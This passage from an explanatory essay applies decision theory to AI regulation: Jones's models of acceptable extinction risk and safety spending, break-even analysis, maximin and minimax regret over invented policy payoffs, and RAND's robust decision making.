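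Giving more weight to future people can raise or lower the acceptable risk. In the case of infinite consumption and γ = 2, Jones lowers the discount rate so that later lives count for more. If AI does not change the death rate, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent, because extinction now destroys a more valuable future. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 per cent, because future people would live longer too.

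That last figure is better read as a warning about the model than as advice. It comes from adding up well-being across everyone who will ever live, so a large enough gain in lifespans can outweigh a 90 per cent chance of human extinction. Jones also notes that his model treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, and that many people disagree. The model also considers a narrow choice. A follow-up essay for non-economists, *'The AI Dilemma': An Extension for EAs*, allows for economic growth from sources other than AI and finds that this weakens the case for accepting a high risk.

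### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Jones's later work assumes that AI development will go ahead and turns to what society should pay to make it safer. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), people divide their income between consumption and spending that lowers a one-time risk of extinction. If s is the share of income that goes on safety, the best choice satisfies

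s / (1 − s) = η × δ × Ṽ.

In this equation δ is the risk of extinction that remains at that level of spending, Ṽ is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. US agencies value a life at around $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption. With a 1 per cent risk and a low guess of 0.01 for η, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so the country should spend nearly 2 per cent of its income.

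The full model gives a much larger figure. Its baseline assumes a 1 per cent risk of extinction over ten years, half of which spending could remove. Spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable risk. The baseline also sets risk aversion at 2 and gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for a decade, which cuts the risk from 1 to 0.67 per cent.

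| Change to the baseline | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove a fifth of the risk, not half | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk, not half | 7.2% |
| A future generation as large as today's also counts | 29.5% |

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with these inputs drawn at random, including a risk anywhere between 0 and 2 per cent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in about 65 per cent of the runs and zero in a third. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that Jones now recommends spending at least 1 per cent of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

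The runs in which the best level of spending is zero matter as much as the average. Spending isn't worth the money if the risk is too small or too hard to reduce. With the other inputs at their baseline values, the best level falls to zero once the risk drops below about 0.24 per cent. FRI's median sceptic puts the risk at 0.12 per cent for the whole period to 2100, so on this model the sceptic should spend nothing. Most estimates from the AI experts and concerned participants are well above the threshold, although they already include a guess about what governments will do.

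The model's weakest input is the effectiveness of safety spending. The value of a statistical life comes from decades of research on what people pay to avoid danger, but nobody has measured how much AI risk a given sum would remove. Jones draws this quantity evenly from a range between nothing and almost everything, so the average run assumes that safety spending works rather well. Eight per cent of GDP would be about $2.5 trillion a year, and it is unclear what a government could buy with it. The model supports the more modest claim that, if some safety work is effective and the risk is around 1 per cent, the case for paying for it does not depend on any unusual moral view.

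Shulman and Thornley also argue, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies governments spending much more than they do on preventing catastrophes in general. Counting all future generations would justify imposing extreme costs on people alive today, and they think a democratic government cannot do that.

### When the worst cases dominate

In Jones's models, the worst outcome has a fixed value. The economist Martin Weitzman used climate change to show what can happen when it does not. Phillips-Robins explains the problem with an IPCC estimate that if carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubles, there is a 90 per cent chance of between two and five degrees of warming. That leaves about a 5 per cent chance of more than five. If the probabilities follow a bell curve, nearly all of that 5 per cent lies just above five degrees. If they have a "fat tail",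 meaning that extreme values become rarer only slowly, the chance of warming above ten degrees could be more than 1 per cent. The existing data are not enough to tell which case is correct.

Weitzman's "dismal theorem" states that, under certain assumptions about uncertainty and people's preferences, the expected loss from such a tail is infinite. In a simple version, the harm doubles each time consumption halves, as it does under one of the standard formulas for well-being, and each further halving is half as likely as the one before. Each step then adds the same amount to the expected loss, because the harm doubles while its probability halves. The steps never end, so the total is infinite, which implies that society should give up almost everything it has to reduce the danger. If each halving were only a quarter as likely as the last, the additions would shrink and the total would be finite.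 Whether the expected loss is infinite can therefore depend on a small difference in the shape of the tail, which no amount of ordinary data would reveal.

William Nordhaus, another leading economist of climate change, replied that the theorem holds only under narrow conditions. The tail must be very fat, people must be strongly averse to risk, and society must be unable to learn and change course in time. AI may come closer than climate change to meeting the last condition. Warming takes decades and can be measured along the way, whereas the people most worried about AI think a dangerous system might give little warning.

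Phillips-Robins points out that human extinction also sets a limit on the possible loss, and that treating extinction as infinitely bad is implausible, since people accept small risks of death for the sake of other things. But the expected loss then depends on the cost the analyst assigns to extinction. The legal scholar and judge Richard Posner put the minimum at $600 trillion. At that value, a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction is an expected loss of $600 billion, and a 20 per cent chance is $120 trillion. Someone who sets the cost a hundred times higher can justify the same policies with a hundredth of the probability.

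This leads to what philosophers call fanaticism, in which a tiny chance of an enormous loss outweighs everything else. Some scientists once suggested that a particle accelerator had a tiny chance of destroying the Earth, and counting extinction as a large enough loss would have ruled out building one. Phillips-Robins replies that people should become more suspicious of a claim as its stakes grow. A claim that a programme will save billions of lives is more likely to rest on a miscalculation than a claim that it will save ten. If a claim's credibility falls faster than its stakes rise, a larger promised benefit lowers the programme's expected value.

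The charge of fanaticism has force against a rule that rests on a one-in-a-million chance, but little against someone who puts the risk from AI at 5 or 10 per cent, since people routinely insure against less likely events. Phillips-Robins would still ask for an argument in words alongside the numbers whenever a calculation depends on a small probability of a huge loss.

### How likely must the harm be?

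An agency can sometimes avoid choosing a probability by working backwards. In break-even analysis, also called threshold analysis, an economist starts with a rule's cost and calculates how likely the harm would have to be for the rule to pay for itself. If the rule costs C and removes a fraction e of the risk of a loss L, it breaks even at the probability

p* = C / (e × L).

Officials then only have to judge whether the true probability is above or below p*, which is easier than agreeing on what it is.

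Suppose the rule costs $10 billion in total and removes 1 per cent of the risk of extinction (both figures are invented). With Posner's $600 trillion and no discounting, p* is about 0.17 per cent. The median concerned forecaster would easily support the rule, and the median sceptic would narrowly oppose it. If the rule removed 2 per cent of the risk, p* would fall to 0.08 per cent and both would support it. If it removed only a hundredth of 1 per cent, p* would be 17 per cent, and even the concerned forecaster would find it only just worthwhile. Although the two forecasters' estimates of the risk are far apart, whether they should support the rule depends at least as much on how much of the risk it removes.

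US regulators have official grounds for using this method. Circular A-4 is the guidance on regulatory analysis that the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) gives to federal agencies. Its 2003 version suggests a break-even calculation when an agency cannot quantify an important benefit. OMB's *Issuance of Revised OMB Circular No. A-4* (2023) replaced that version in November 2023. According to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4*, the new text lowered the discount rate to 2 per cent and explained when agencies could count effects outside the country. In January 2025 an executive order (White House, 2025) directed OMB to revoke the 2023 text and reinstate the older one, so the 2003 version applies again.

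The change makes it harder to justify rules against distant dangers. Under the 2003 circular, agencies are to use discount rates of 3 and 7 per cent. A loss of $100 thirty years from now counts as $55 today at 2 per cent, $41 at 3 per cent and $13 at 7 per cent. The break-even probability for a rule against a catastrophe thirty years away is therefore about four times as high at 7 per cent as it was at 2 per cent.

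Circular A-4 is also limited to formal rules, which leaves out much of what a government might do about AI, such as paying for research or hiring testers. A sister document, Circular A-94, applies to federal spending programmes. OMB director Vought's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* restored its 1992 version in April 2025. For each new rule, even one that passes the break-even test, the January 2025 order also requires agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal.

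Agencies do not always have to follow the results of a cost-benefit analysis. The National Law Review's *DOT Issues Final Rule to Reinstate and Expand Agency Enforcement* (2026) describes new procedures at the US Department of Transportation that let officials skip the analysis if they explain why the safety need makes it unwarranted. Officials may also issue a rule that fails the analysis if they explain why.

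### Does this only move the quarrel?

Critics of expected value object that it settles nothing, because people just argue about probabilities and payoffs instead of policies. They add that an official who wants a particular answer can choose the inputs that produce it. Both objections are fair when an agency publishes only a single total, but weaker when it also shows how much each input would have to change to alter the choice, since most inputs turn out not to matter.

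In the worked example, the observers disagree about capacity measures because they give the manageable world different probabilities, even though they are furthest apart on the severe world. If the concerned observer thought the severe world impossible and moved its 20 per cent to the benign world, capacity measures would still beat no new rules, by 92.6 to 88. The sceptic would prefer capacity measures if they thought the manageable world 9 per cent likely instead of 4.9. So the two should be arguing about ordinary, containable harms, on which there is far more evidence than on extinction.

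The cost of the measures matters even more. If a better design cut the measures' loss in the benign world from 2 points to 1, the sceptic would prefer them to no new rules without changing any belief about AI. An audit of what companies spend on disclosure and testing could therefore do more to help the two agree on policy than another round of forecasts.

The choice of a stricter policy depends instead on the probability of catastrophe, so the observers cannot avoid arguing about it. With the probability of the manageable world held at 30 per cent, the concerned observer would switch from capacity measures to licensing if the severe world were more than about 26 per cent likely, and to a pause only above about 54 per cent. For the sceptic, licensing scores nearly 18 points lower than having no new rules. Almost all of that gap comes from the growth and inventions that permits would hold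 back in a benign world, so no plausible saving on paperwork would close it.

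## What do worst-case and regret rules recommend?

Expected value needs a probability for every world, and the two observers in the worked example do not share one. Two other rules need only the payoffs. The statistician Abraham Wald studied maximin, under which a government chooses the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. In a 1951 review of Wald's work, Leonard Savage objected that the rule considers nothing but worst cases. He proposed minimax regret, under which the government chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest. In the notation of Dominitz and Manski, where w(c, s) is the payoff of policy c in world s, maximin solves

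max over c of [ min over s of w(c, s) ],

and minimax regret solves

min over c of [ max over s of ( max over d of w(d, s) − w(c, s) ) ].

The expression in round brackets is the regret of c in s. To apply the rules, a government finds each policy's lowest payoff and its highest regret across the three worlds.

| | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 0 | 60 |
| Capacity measures | 15 | 45 |
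| Licensing | 40 | 20 |
| Pause | 60 | 40 |

Maximin selects the pause, which guarantees at least 60 points. Minimax regret selects licensing, which never scores more than 20 points below the best available policy. Neither rule selects capacity measures, although these had the highest expected value for the concerned observer and came within a point of the highest for the sceptic.

The rules also require different information about payoffs. Maximin requires only a ranking of outcomes, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains, while minimax regret requires numerical payoffs that can be subtracted from each other. A government that considers a catastrophe worse than slow growth, but cannot say how much worse, can use maximin but not minimax regret.

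### When is it reasonable to plan for the worst?

Maximin gives bad advice in many ordinary cases. Suppose a new technology would bring benefits of $2 billion a year at best and a net loss of $10 million at worst, and nobody knows the probabilities. Maximin favours a ban. The legal scholar Sunstein (2024) gives this example in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* and would reject the ban if the country could easily bear the loss. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, because it is likely to reduce well-being, but finds it attractive under certain conditions.

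The best-known conditions come from the philosopher John Rawls, who used maximin in his theory of justice, and from Stephen Gardiner, who adapted them in 2006 for environmental dangers. In Gardiner's version, maximin is appropriate when

- decision makers have no reliable probabilities;
- they care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
- the policies they would reject could have unacceptable outcomes;
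- the threats they consider are credible.

Gardiner illustrates the idea with a choice between option A, which brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B, which brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who has no idea of the odds should take B, because an extra $50 is not worth the chance of being shot.

Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change…*, call a rule of this kind a catastrophic precautionary principle. Such a rule goes further than the precautionary approach in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Gardiner's rule can require measures that fail a standard cost-benefit test, and *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* criticises it and similar versions. *There is no core to precaution* denies that any single decision rule captures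 what careful people do, citing practices from navigation as counterexamples.

Sunstein considers the objection that Gardiner's conditions make the rule trivial. A society should obviously remove a danger of catastrophe if it can do so while giving up almost nothing it values. Real disputes are about precautions that require giving up a lot, and for those the second condition usually fails.

Economists have long objected that maximin makes sense only for someone infinitely averse to risk. Such a person would refuse a 99.9999 per cent chance of great wealth because of a tiny chance of disaster. Sunstein replies that the probabilities in this example are known, whereas maximin is for cases in which nobody knows them. He accepts that the objection could work even when people know only that the probability lies within a low range, such as 0.02 to 0.05 per cent. He also thinks regulators rarely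 face cases with no usable range at all.

AI may fall between these cases. A government that accepts the range of FRI's forecasts, about 0.1 to 20 per cent, as a rough guide has more information than Gardiner's first condition allows, but a government that agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that the numbers have no sound basis meets the condition. Narayanan and Kapoor see rejecting the forecasts as a reason against restrictions, but it also removes one obstacle to the precautionary argument for restrictions.

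### Does the argument apply to AI?

Tokson makes this precautionary argument about AI. He argues that when a new technology poses a nontrivial risk of catastrophe that nobody can quantify, policymakers can maximise welfare by choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Since many experts warn of such a risk from AI, he concludes that meaningful regulation is better than leaving the industry alone or taking a flexible wait-and-see approach. He cites SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models, as a small step in the right direction.

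In the worked example, maximin ranks licensing above both no new rules and capacity measures. But it ranks the pause above licensing for the same reason, so anyone who uses maximin to justify moderate rules has to explain why it does not also justify a ban. Tokson accepts that regulation could be unjustified if the benefits it impedes outweigh the harms it prevents. That limit is sensible, but it comes from weighing benefits against harms, which maximin does not do.

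Gardiner's conditions can justify stopping at licensing instead of going on to the pause. Moving from no new rules to licensing lowers the payoff in the benign world by 20 points and raises the worst payoff from 0 to 40. Moving from licensing to the pause lowers the payoff by another 20 points in the benign world and by 25 in the manageable one, and raises the worst payoff from 40 to 60. The second move therefore gives up more for less added protection, and the conditions support it only if a payoff of 40 is still unacceptable. They favour licensing if 40 stands for a terrible decade from which the country recovers, but may favour the pause if it stands for a large remaining chance of extinction.

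The condition that decision-makers care little for gains is the hardest for AI to meet. Gardiner argued that climate change met it because the cost of stabilising emissions, though large, was manageable for the world economy. Sunstein disagrees, because a maximin climate policy would raise energy prices and probably increase unemployment and poverty. He says that eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Jones's models support him on health, because people in them accept a much larger risk when they expect AI to halve the death rate.

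Past applications of the rule also give reason for caution. Gardiner's example was genetically modified crops, and the philosopher Jon Elster's was nuclear power. Sunstein considers both badly out of date and points out that aggressive regulation of modified crops could deprive very poor people of cheap nutrition.

Sunstein does not rule out maximin for AI. He thinks the rule makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains do not differ hugely, and following it would not cause extremely large losses. He considers strong protective measures reasonable when a genuine catastrophe has an unknown probability and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he names AI as a possible case. He leaves the hardest cases to judgement.

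A government can also be cautious without adopting the full maximin rule. *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Farber, 2022) describes a series of increasingly strict principles that Sunstein has proposed. The mildest only requires regulators to consider unlikely catastrophes. A stricter one adds a margin of safety, whose size depends on what it costs, much as people decide how much insurance to buy. The strictest requires regulators to identify the worst case and try to eliminate it. In the worked example, these principles roughly correspond to capacity measures, licensing and the pause. Farber calls maximin "a blunt tool", particularly when precautions are expensive or require giving up large opportunities.

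### What if caution is also dangerous?

Maximin selects the pause because the pause is assumed to score 60 in every world. But a pause in one country might let a less careful rival build the most powerful systems. The table could include a fourth world in which another country builds a dangerous system whatever this government does, and catastrophe follows. The payoffs there might be 3 for no new rules, 3 for capacity measures, 2 for licensing and 1 for the pause, because restrictions would reduce the benefits received before the catastrophe. Across all four worlds, the policies' worst payoffs would then be 0, 3, 2 and 1 in the same order, so maximin would select capacity measures.

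This is an odd reason to change policy, because capacity measures win by a single point in a world where the government's choice hardly matters, while their 45-point disadvantage against the pause in the severe world no longer counts. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, criticise maximin because, if every option does badly in some disaster, a tiny difference there can outweigh large differences everywhere else. Minimax regret avoids this problem. No policy has a regret above 2 in the fourth world, so licensing still wins with a largest regret of 20.

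A government that follows maximin can also run out of money. Sunstein imagines a society facing many possible catastrophes of unknown probability and other serious dangers that it knows are likely. If it spends heavily on eliminating even one possible catastrophe, it may have nothing left for a lesser harm with a 90 per cent chance of happening. AI is one of several technologies that some experts consider catastrophic, so an argument that ignores costs would apply to the others too.

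### Why count regret instead?

Planners like minimax regret partly because it gives most weight to the worlds in which their decision matters. Anderson and Zachary use the example of a planner deciding how much electricity generation Britain needs, without knowing whether homes will switch to hydrogen heating. If they do, the country will have to pay for new hydrogen infrastructure, whatever the planner decides. That cost could still determine the result under maximin. Under minimax regret it cancels out, because the planner compares options only within the same scenario.

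Anderson and Zachary also compared the two rules on random problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, drawing every cost at random between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 when they minimised the worst cost and 0.329 when they minimised the largest regret. The regret rule's advantage was modest, at about 4 per cent, and these problems are far simpler than AI policy.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson devised a case in which the rules differ on which choice is cautious. Officials can treat a dying lake with iron acetate, which will do some harm to animals that drink the water. Some scientists think the treatment will save the lake, others think the lake will recover without it, and others think the lake will die either way. The death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5.

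| | Treatment works | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 | 5 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | 7 |

Under maximin, the officials should do nothing, because treatment could leave them with both a dead lake and harmed animals. Under minimax regret, they should treat the lake, because at worst they waste 5, whereas doing nothing could forgo a gain of 7. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Hansson considers maximin the precautionary choice, since precaution means avoiding the worst outcome. Chisholm and Clarke (1993) preferred minimax regret because it gives some weight to benefits forgone and can support protective measures that might not work. A costly AI rule might also fail to prevent a catastrophe. Under maximin, that possibility counts against the rule, while under minimax regret the failure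 adds only the wasted cost.

The economist Charles Manski has defended minimax regret for problems in which no amount of data can reveal the truth. Suppose a government asks AI developers whether they had a serious incident last year. Sixty per cent reply, and half of those report one. The true share among all developers could be anything from 30 per cent, if none of the firms that didn't reply had an incident, to 70 per cent, if all of them did. Asking more firms would not narrow this range if 40 per cent of them still failed to reply.

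Now suppose a rule would prevent the incidents and is worth its cost if more than a share c of developers have them, where c is between 30 and 70 per cent. If the government adopts the rule, its largest regret is c − 30, which occurs if the true share is 30 per cent. If it does not, its largest regret is 70 − c, which occurs if the true share is 70 per cent. Minimax regret therefore favours the rule whenever c is below 50 per cent, the midpoint of the range. Maximin is equivalent to assuming the true share is 70 per cent, so it favours the rule whenever c is below 70 per cent.

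Manski defends minimax regret on the grounds that a policy's largest regret measures how far it could be from the best choice, whatever the truth turns out to be. Dominitz and Manski repeat this defence in a paper about how well AI systems can handle missing data, which does not discuss AI regulation. The defence is most persuasive when known facts fix the ends of the range, as the response rate does in the survey. In AI policy, governments have no comparable fact to show how bad the severe world could be, so the analyst has to supply the limits.

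### Can an option nobody chooses change the result?

Suppose diplomats propose a global AI treaty that would be extremely expensive if AI is harmless but would completely prevent a catastrophe. Its payoffs would be 10 in the benign world, 20 in the manageable world and 100 in the severe world. The best available payoff in the severe world rises from 60 to 100, so every other policy's regret there rises by 40. The largest regret is now 60 for licensing, 40 for the pause and 90 for the treaty. The minimax regret choice switches from licensing to the pause, even though nobody chooses the treaty or has learned anything new about licensing or the pause.

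If the government compares the options two at a time, licensing still beats each of the other four, including the pause. It loses to the pause only when the treaty is also an option. Anderson and Zachary give an example of three options that form a cycle, where each beats the next when a planner considers only those two.

An option that appeals to optimists can move the result in the other direction. An example would be a state-funded programme to develop AI as fast as possible, which would yield far more than any other option in the benign world and nothing in the other two.

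| Option added | Payoffs (benign/manageable/severe) | Policy chosen | Its largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | Licensing | 20 |
| Global treaty | 10/20/100 | Pause | 40 |
| Crash programme | 130/0/0 | Capacity measures | 45 |
| More promising crash programme | 160/0/0 | No new rules | 60 |

Any of the four original policies can therefore win, depending on which losing option someone adds. Anderson and Zachary prove more generally that if an option is the single best in at least one scenario, adding some losing option will make it the minimax-regret choice. They warn that firms could exploit this when submitting competing projects to a public planner. In AI policy, a developer or campaign group could do the same by proposing a measure it never expects the government to adopt.

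The dependence on the menu is sometimes reasonable. If the treaty is feasible, more could be saved in the severe world than the government had thought, and a policy that leaves the country exposed there looks worse by comparison. A proposal also has no effect unless it would be the best option in at least one world. Officials can therefore limit manipulation by asking whether a proposed option is feasible and whether its claimed payoff is credible. The treaty, for example, would require rival countries to agree, so one government cannot choose it alone.

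Anderson and Zachary suggest measuring each policy against the median option in each world instead of the best one, which reduces the influence of extreme claims. In the worked example, this rule selects licensing both with and without the treaty. Adding either crash programme still moves the choice to capacity measures, but raising the promised payoff from 130 to 160 makes no further difference. Maximin avoids this weakness because a new option leaves the worst payoffs of the others unchanged.

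The result can also depend on whether officials consider measures separately or together. In one of Anderson and Zachary's examples, a planner considers two identical, independent projects. Going ahead with a project leads to a regret of 3 in one scenario, and not going ahead leads to a regret of 4 in the other. If the planner considers each project separately, both go ahead, because 3 is smaller than 4. If the planner considers them together, the largest possible regret is 6 for doing both, 8 for doing neither and 4 for doing one, so only one goes ahead. Similarly, a government might adopt both testing and incident reporting if it assesses them separately, but only one if it assesses them as a package.

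### How much worse is a catastrophe?

Minimax regret does not use probabilities, but its recommendation depends on the value someone gives to a catastrophe. In the worked example, it recommends licensing partly because licensing has a value of 40 in the severe world. If that value were below 20, licensing's regret would exceed 40 and the rule would recommend the pause. The pause's largest regret would still be 40, because it comes from the benign world.

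People who agree on how well licensing works could still disagree about this payoff. In the severe world, no new rules score 0 and the pause scores 60, so licensing prevents two-thirds of the loss that a pause would prevent. Let the payoff of an unrestrained catastrophe be L instead of 0, and suppose licensing still prevents two-thirds of the loss. Its regret is then

(60 − L) / 3.

With L at 0, the regret is 20. With L at −60, it is 40, and licensing ties with the pause. If L is any lower, the pause wins. A government's decision would therefore change if it judged a catastrophe to be only a little more than twice as bad, relative to a pause. Someone could easily set L far below −60 if they count the loss of all future generations, but might not if they count only people alive today.

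As catastrophe becomes worse, regrets in the severe world grow until they exceed all others, and Savage's minimax regret rule then leads to the same choice as Wald's maximin rule. Minimax regret is less pessimistic than maximin only while the losses in different worlds are roughly comparable in size. If extinction counts as almost infinitely bad, replacing expected value with minimax regret does not avoid fanaticism. It may make the problem worse, because a low probability no longer reduces the weight of the loss.

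### Who decides which worlds count?

Britain's electricity planners have used minimax regret for years, and their experience shows how much the rule's recommendations depend on the list of scenarios. Each year, the system operator recommends how much generating capacity to secure for a future winter. If it secures too little, it risks blackouts, which it valued in its 2015 report at £17,000 per megawatt-hour of lost supply. Each megawatt it secures beyond what is needed wastes about £49,000. In that report, the operator considered 19 scenarios for the winter of 2019–20, including different levels of demand, renewable generation and cold weather.

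Anderson and Zachary found that only two of the 19 scenarios, the most extreme on each side, determined the result of 47.8 gigawatts. The other 17 could have changed without affecting it, as long as none became more extreme than those two. More generally, they show that when a planner has to set n continuous quantities, at most n + 1 scenarios determine the result under fairly broad conditions. In 2021 a government-appointed expert panel expressed concern about how extreme the two deciding scenarios were. Anderson and Zachary conclude that minimax rules largely replace the problem of choosing probabilities with the problem of choosing extreme scenarios.

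In the worked example, too, maximin still selects the pause and minimax regret still selects licensing if the manageable world is removed from the table. Yet in the expected-value calculation, that world explains why the observers disagree about capacity measures, and it is the world about which there is most evidence. Under either rule, a government could learn a great deal about ordinary AI harms without any reason to reconsider its choice.

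Removing the severe world instead changes both results. Minimax regret then selects capacity measures, whose largest regret falls to 5. Under maximin, capacity measures and licensing tie, each with a worst payoff of 80. Both rules give the severe world full weight if it is in the table, whether its probability is 0.1 per cent or 20 per cent, and no weight if it is left out.

Someone therefore has to decide how plausible a world must be to go on the list. Gardiner's requirement that threats be credible leaves this decision open, and Sunstein points out that anyone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic is judging its probability. Without a plausibility limit, opponents of AI rules could add their own catastrophes, such as a pandemic that a delayed AI system would have stopped. Whoever writes the list can decide the policy without stating a probability, which makes the decision harder to challenge.

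### Using some information about probabilities

A government can use the forecasts without trusting any one of them. Anderson and Zachary describe a version of minimax that considers a limited set of probability distributions instead of treating every scenario as if it might be certain. In the worked example, the set could be the two observers' beliefs and every mixture of them. The government calculates each policy's expected value under the belief least favourable to that policy, then chooses the policy with the highest value. These values are 76 for capacity measures, 73.5 for licensing, 68 for no new rules and 60 for the pause.

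Applying the same method to regret also selects capacity measures. Their maximum expected regret is 11.5, compared with 19.0 for licensing, 19.5 for no new rules and 39.2 for the pause. Both rules therefore select capacity measures when probabilities are limited to the observers' range, although neither did when probabilities were left out. But adding a more pessimistic belief to the set could give licensing the highest worst-case expected value.

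Another approach, which Farber calls α-maxmin, scores each policy by a weighted average of its best and worst results, with a weight α on the worst. Farber applies it to the expected results of competing models, but it also works on the results in the three worlds. Licensing, for example, scores α × 40 + (1 − α) × 85. The highest-scoring policy is no new rules if α is below about 0.12, capacity measures between 0.12 and 0.34, licensing between 0.34 and 0.56, and the pause above 0.56. The method makes the degree of caution explicit, but its recommendation depends on the choice of α, and results in the manageable world count only when they are a policy's best or worst.

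Setting a minimum acceptable payoff may be easier to explain to the public. Sunstein cites experiments in which most people, when asked how to distribute goods, chose to maximise the average as long as nobody fell below a decent minimum. He thinks a similar rule would make sense for precautions against risk. In the worked example, the government would discard any policy that could score below the minimum, then choose the remaining policy with the highest expected value.

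With a minimum of 15, both the sceptic and the concerned observer choose capacity measures. With a minimum of 40, both choose licensing, and with a minimum of 60, only the pause qualifies. The two can therefore agree on a policy without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is, provided they accept the same payoffs and the same minimum. The sceptic gives up less than a point of expected value to meet a minimum of 15 but nearly 18 points to meet a minimum of 40, and so has much more reason to resist the higher minimum.

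## How does robust decision making test a policy across many futures?

Robust decision making (RDM) takes a proposed policy, looks for the futures in which it would fail, and uses those failures to improve it. Expected value, maximin and minimax regret instead choose from a fixed list of policies. Robert Lempert and colleagues developed RDM around 2000 at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation.

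Robust decision making grew out of an argument about war simulations. In April 1982 Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, and Britain sent a fleet to retake them. Sceptics at RAND challenged colleagues who built combat models to predict the war before the fleet arrived. The modellers declined because they thought their models were good for insight but not prediction. The sceptics wondered how useful that insight could be if nobody trusted the models' predictions. Lempert and his colleagues came to think that a model that forecasts badly can still show which assumptions a plan depends on, if analysts run it thousands of times under different assumptions and compare plans across all the runs.

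RDM also reverses the usual order of work. People normally try to agree on the probabilities and then derive the policy, so opponents can attack a policy by casting doubt on the forecast. RDM analysts start with the policies and ask what would have to be true for each one to be a mistake. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) argues that relying on predictions in these conditions can undermine trust and lead to bad decisions.

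### How the method works

In 2000 David Robalino and Lempert used an early form of RDM to ask whether governments that tax carbon should also subsidise clean technology. In *Tough enough?*, the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) use this study to illustrate the method.

Analysts begin by listing four things: the uncertainties outside the government's control, the policy levers within it, the measures of success, and the relationships that connect them, usually written as a computer model. Robalino and Lempert used 30 uncertain inputs, such as how much harm warming would do and how quickly firms learn from each other about new technology. Their levers were a tax, a subsidy, and both together. They measured success mainly by world economic output over time.

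The next step is to simulate each policy in many futures. Nobody could try every combination of 30 inputs, so Robalino and Lempert used a search program to pick 1,611 combinations that differed as much as possible. Every combination had to reproduce the economic record from 1950 to 2000, but emissions in the middle of this century still varied by up to a factor of ten between futures.

Analysts then look for simple conditions that separate a policy's failures from its successes, a step called scenario discovery. One common algorithm starts with all the runs and repeatedly removes a thin slice of them along one input, choosing the slice whose removal leaves the highest share of failures among the remaining runs. It ends with a description such as "the plan fails if growth is slow and the technology stays expensive". A good description covers most of the failures, includes few successes and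 is short enough for officials to remember. These aims conflict, so analysts have to decide which to favor.

Before such algorithms existed, Robalino and Lempert used statistical methods to find the five most influential inputs. The tax alone did best if warming caused little damage and clean technology spread easily without help. The combination did best in the other futures, and had only a small regret where the tax alone did better. This comparison shows decision-makers the trade-offs between the policies.

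The last step is to revise the policy and test it again. Revisions often add signposts, which are events that trigger a change of course. Robalino and Lempert included signposts from the start. Their subsidy, for example, ended once a technology reached a set market share, or if the technology failed to reach a lower share by a deadline. Finally, they used a program to search for futures that contradicted their conclusion, and it found none.

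Planners in the Colorado River basin used the method to decide which water projects to do first. They worked out the best set of projects for each of many futures, scheduled the projects that appeared in most of the sets first, and held back the rest until it became clearer which future was coming. This is a practical way to find low-regret measures, but it requires a model that can identify the best set in each future.

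### A small version with two worlds

The worked example is simple enough to test by hand if we keep only the benign and severe worlds. Let p be the probability of the severe world. The expected payoffs, still based on invented numbers, are

- no new rules: 100 − 100p
- capacity measures: 98 − 83p
- licensing: 80 − 40p
- pause: 60

We can vary p from 0 to 100 per cent instead of choosing a single value. The table shows the range of p over which each policy is the best, and the range over which it is within a given tolerance of the best.

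| Policy | Best | Within 1 point | Within 2 points | Within 5 points | Within 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 0–12% | 0–18% | 0–24% | 0–41% | 0–60% |
| Capacity measures | 12–42% | 6–44% | 0–47% | 0–52% | 0–70% |
| Licensing | 42–50% | 40–53% | 37–55% | 30–63% | 0–100% |
| Pause | 50–100% | 48–100% | 45–100% | 40–100% | 22–100% |

Suppose a committee accepts any policy within 2 points of the best. Members who put the probability of the severe world at 1, 10 and 40 per cent can all accept capacity measures, so they don't need to settle their 40-fold disagreement. A member who says 60 per cent can accept only the pause, so the difference between 40 and 60 per cent does matter to the committee. To agree on capacity measures with that member, it would have to tolerate a shortfall of nearly 12 points.

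Much of this result depends on the tolerance. Capacity measures are acceptable at a probability of zero only because they lose exactly 2 points in the benign world. With a tolerance of 1 point, they become acceptable only above about 6 per cent, so the median sceptic in FRI's study, who put the probability at 0.12 per cent, would reject them. With a tolerance of 20 points, licensing is acceptable to everyone, which is the same result that minimax regret gives. A committee that cannot agree on a probability may find it just as hard to agree on a tolerance. But setting a tolerance means judging how much loss to accept for the sake of agreement, and elected officials are better placed to do that than to estimate the risk from AI.

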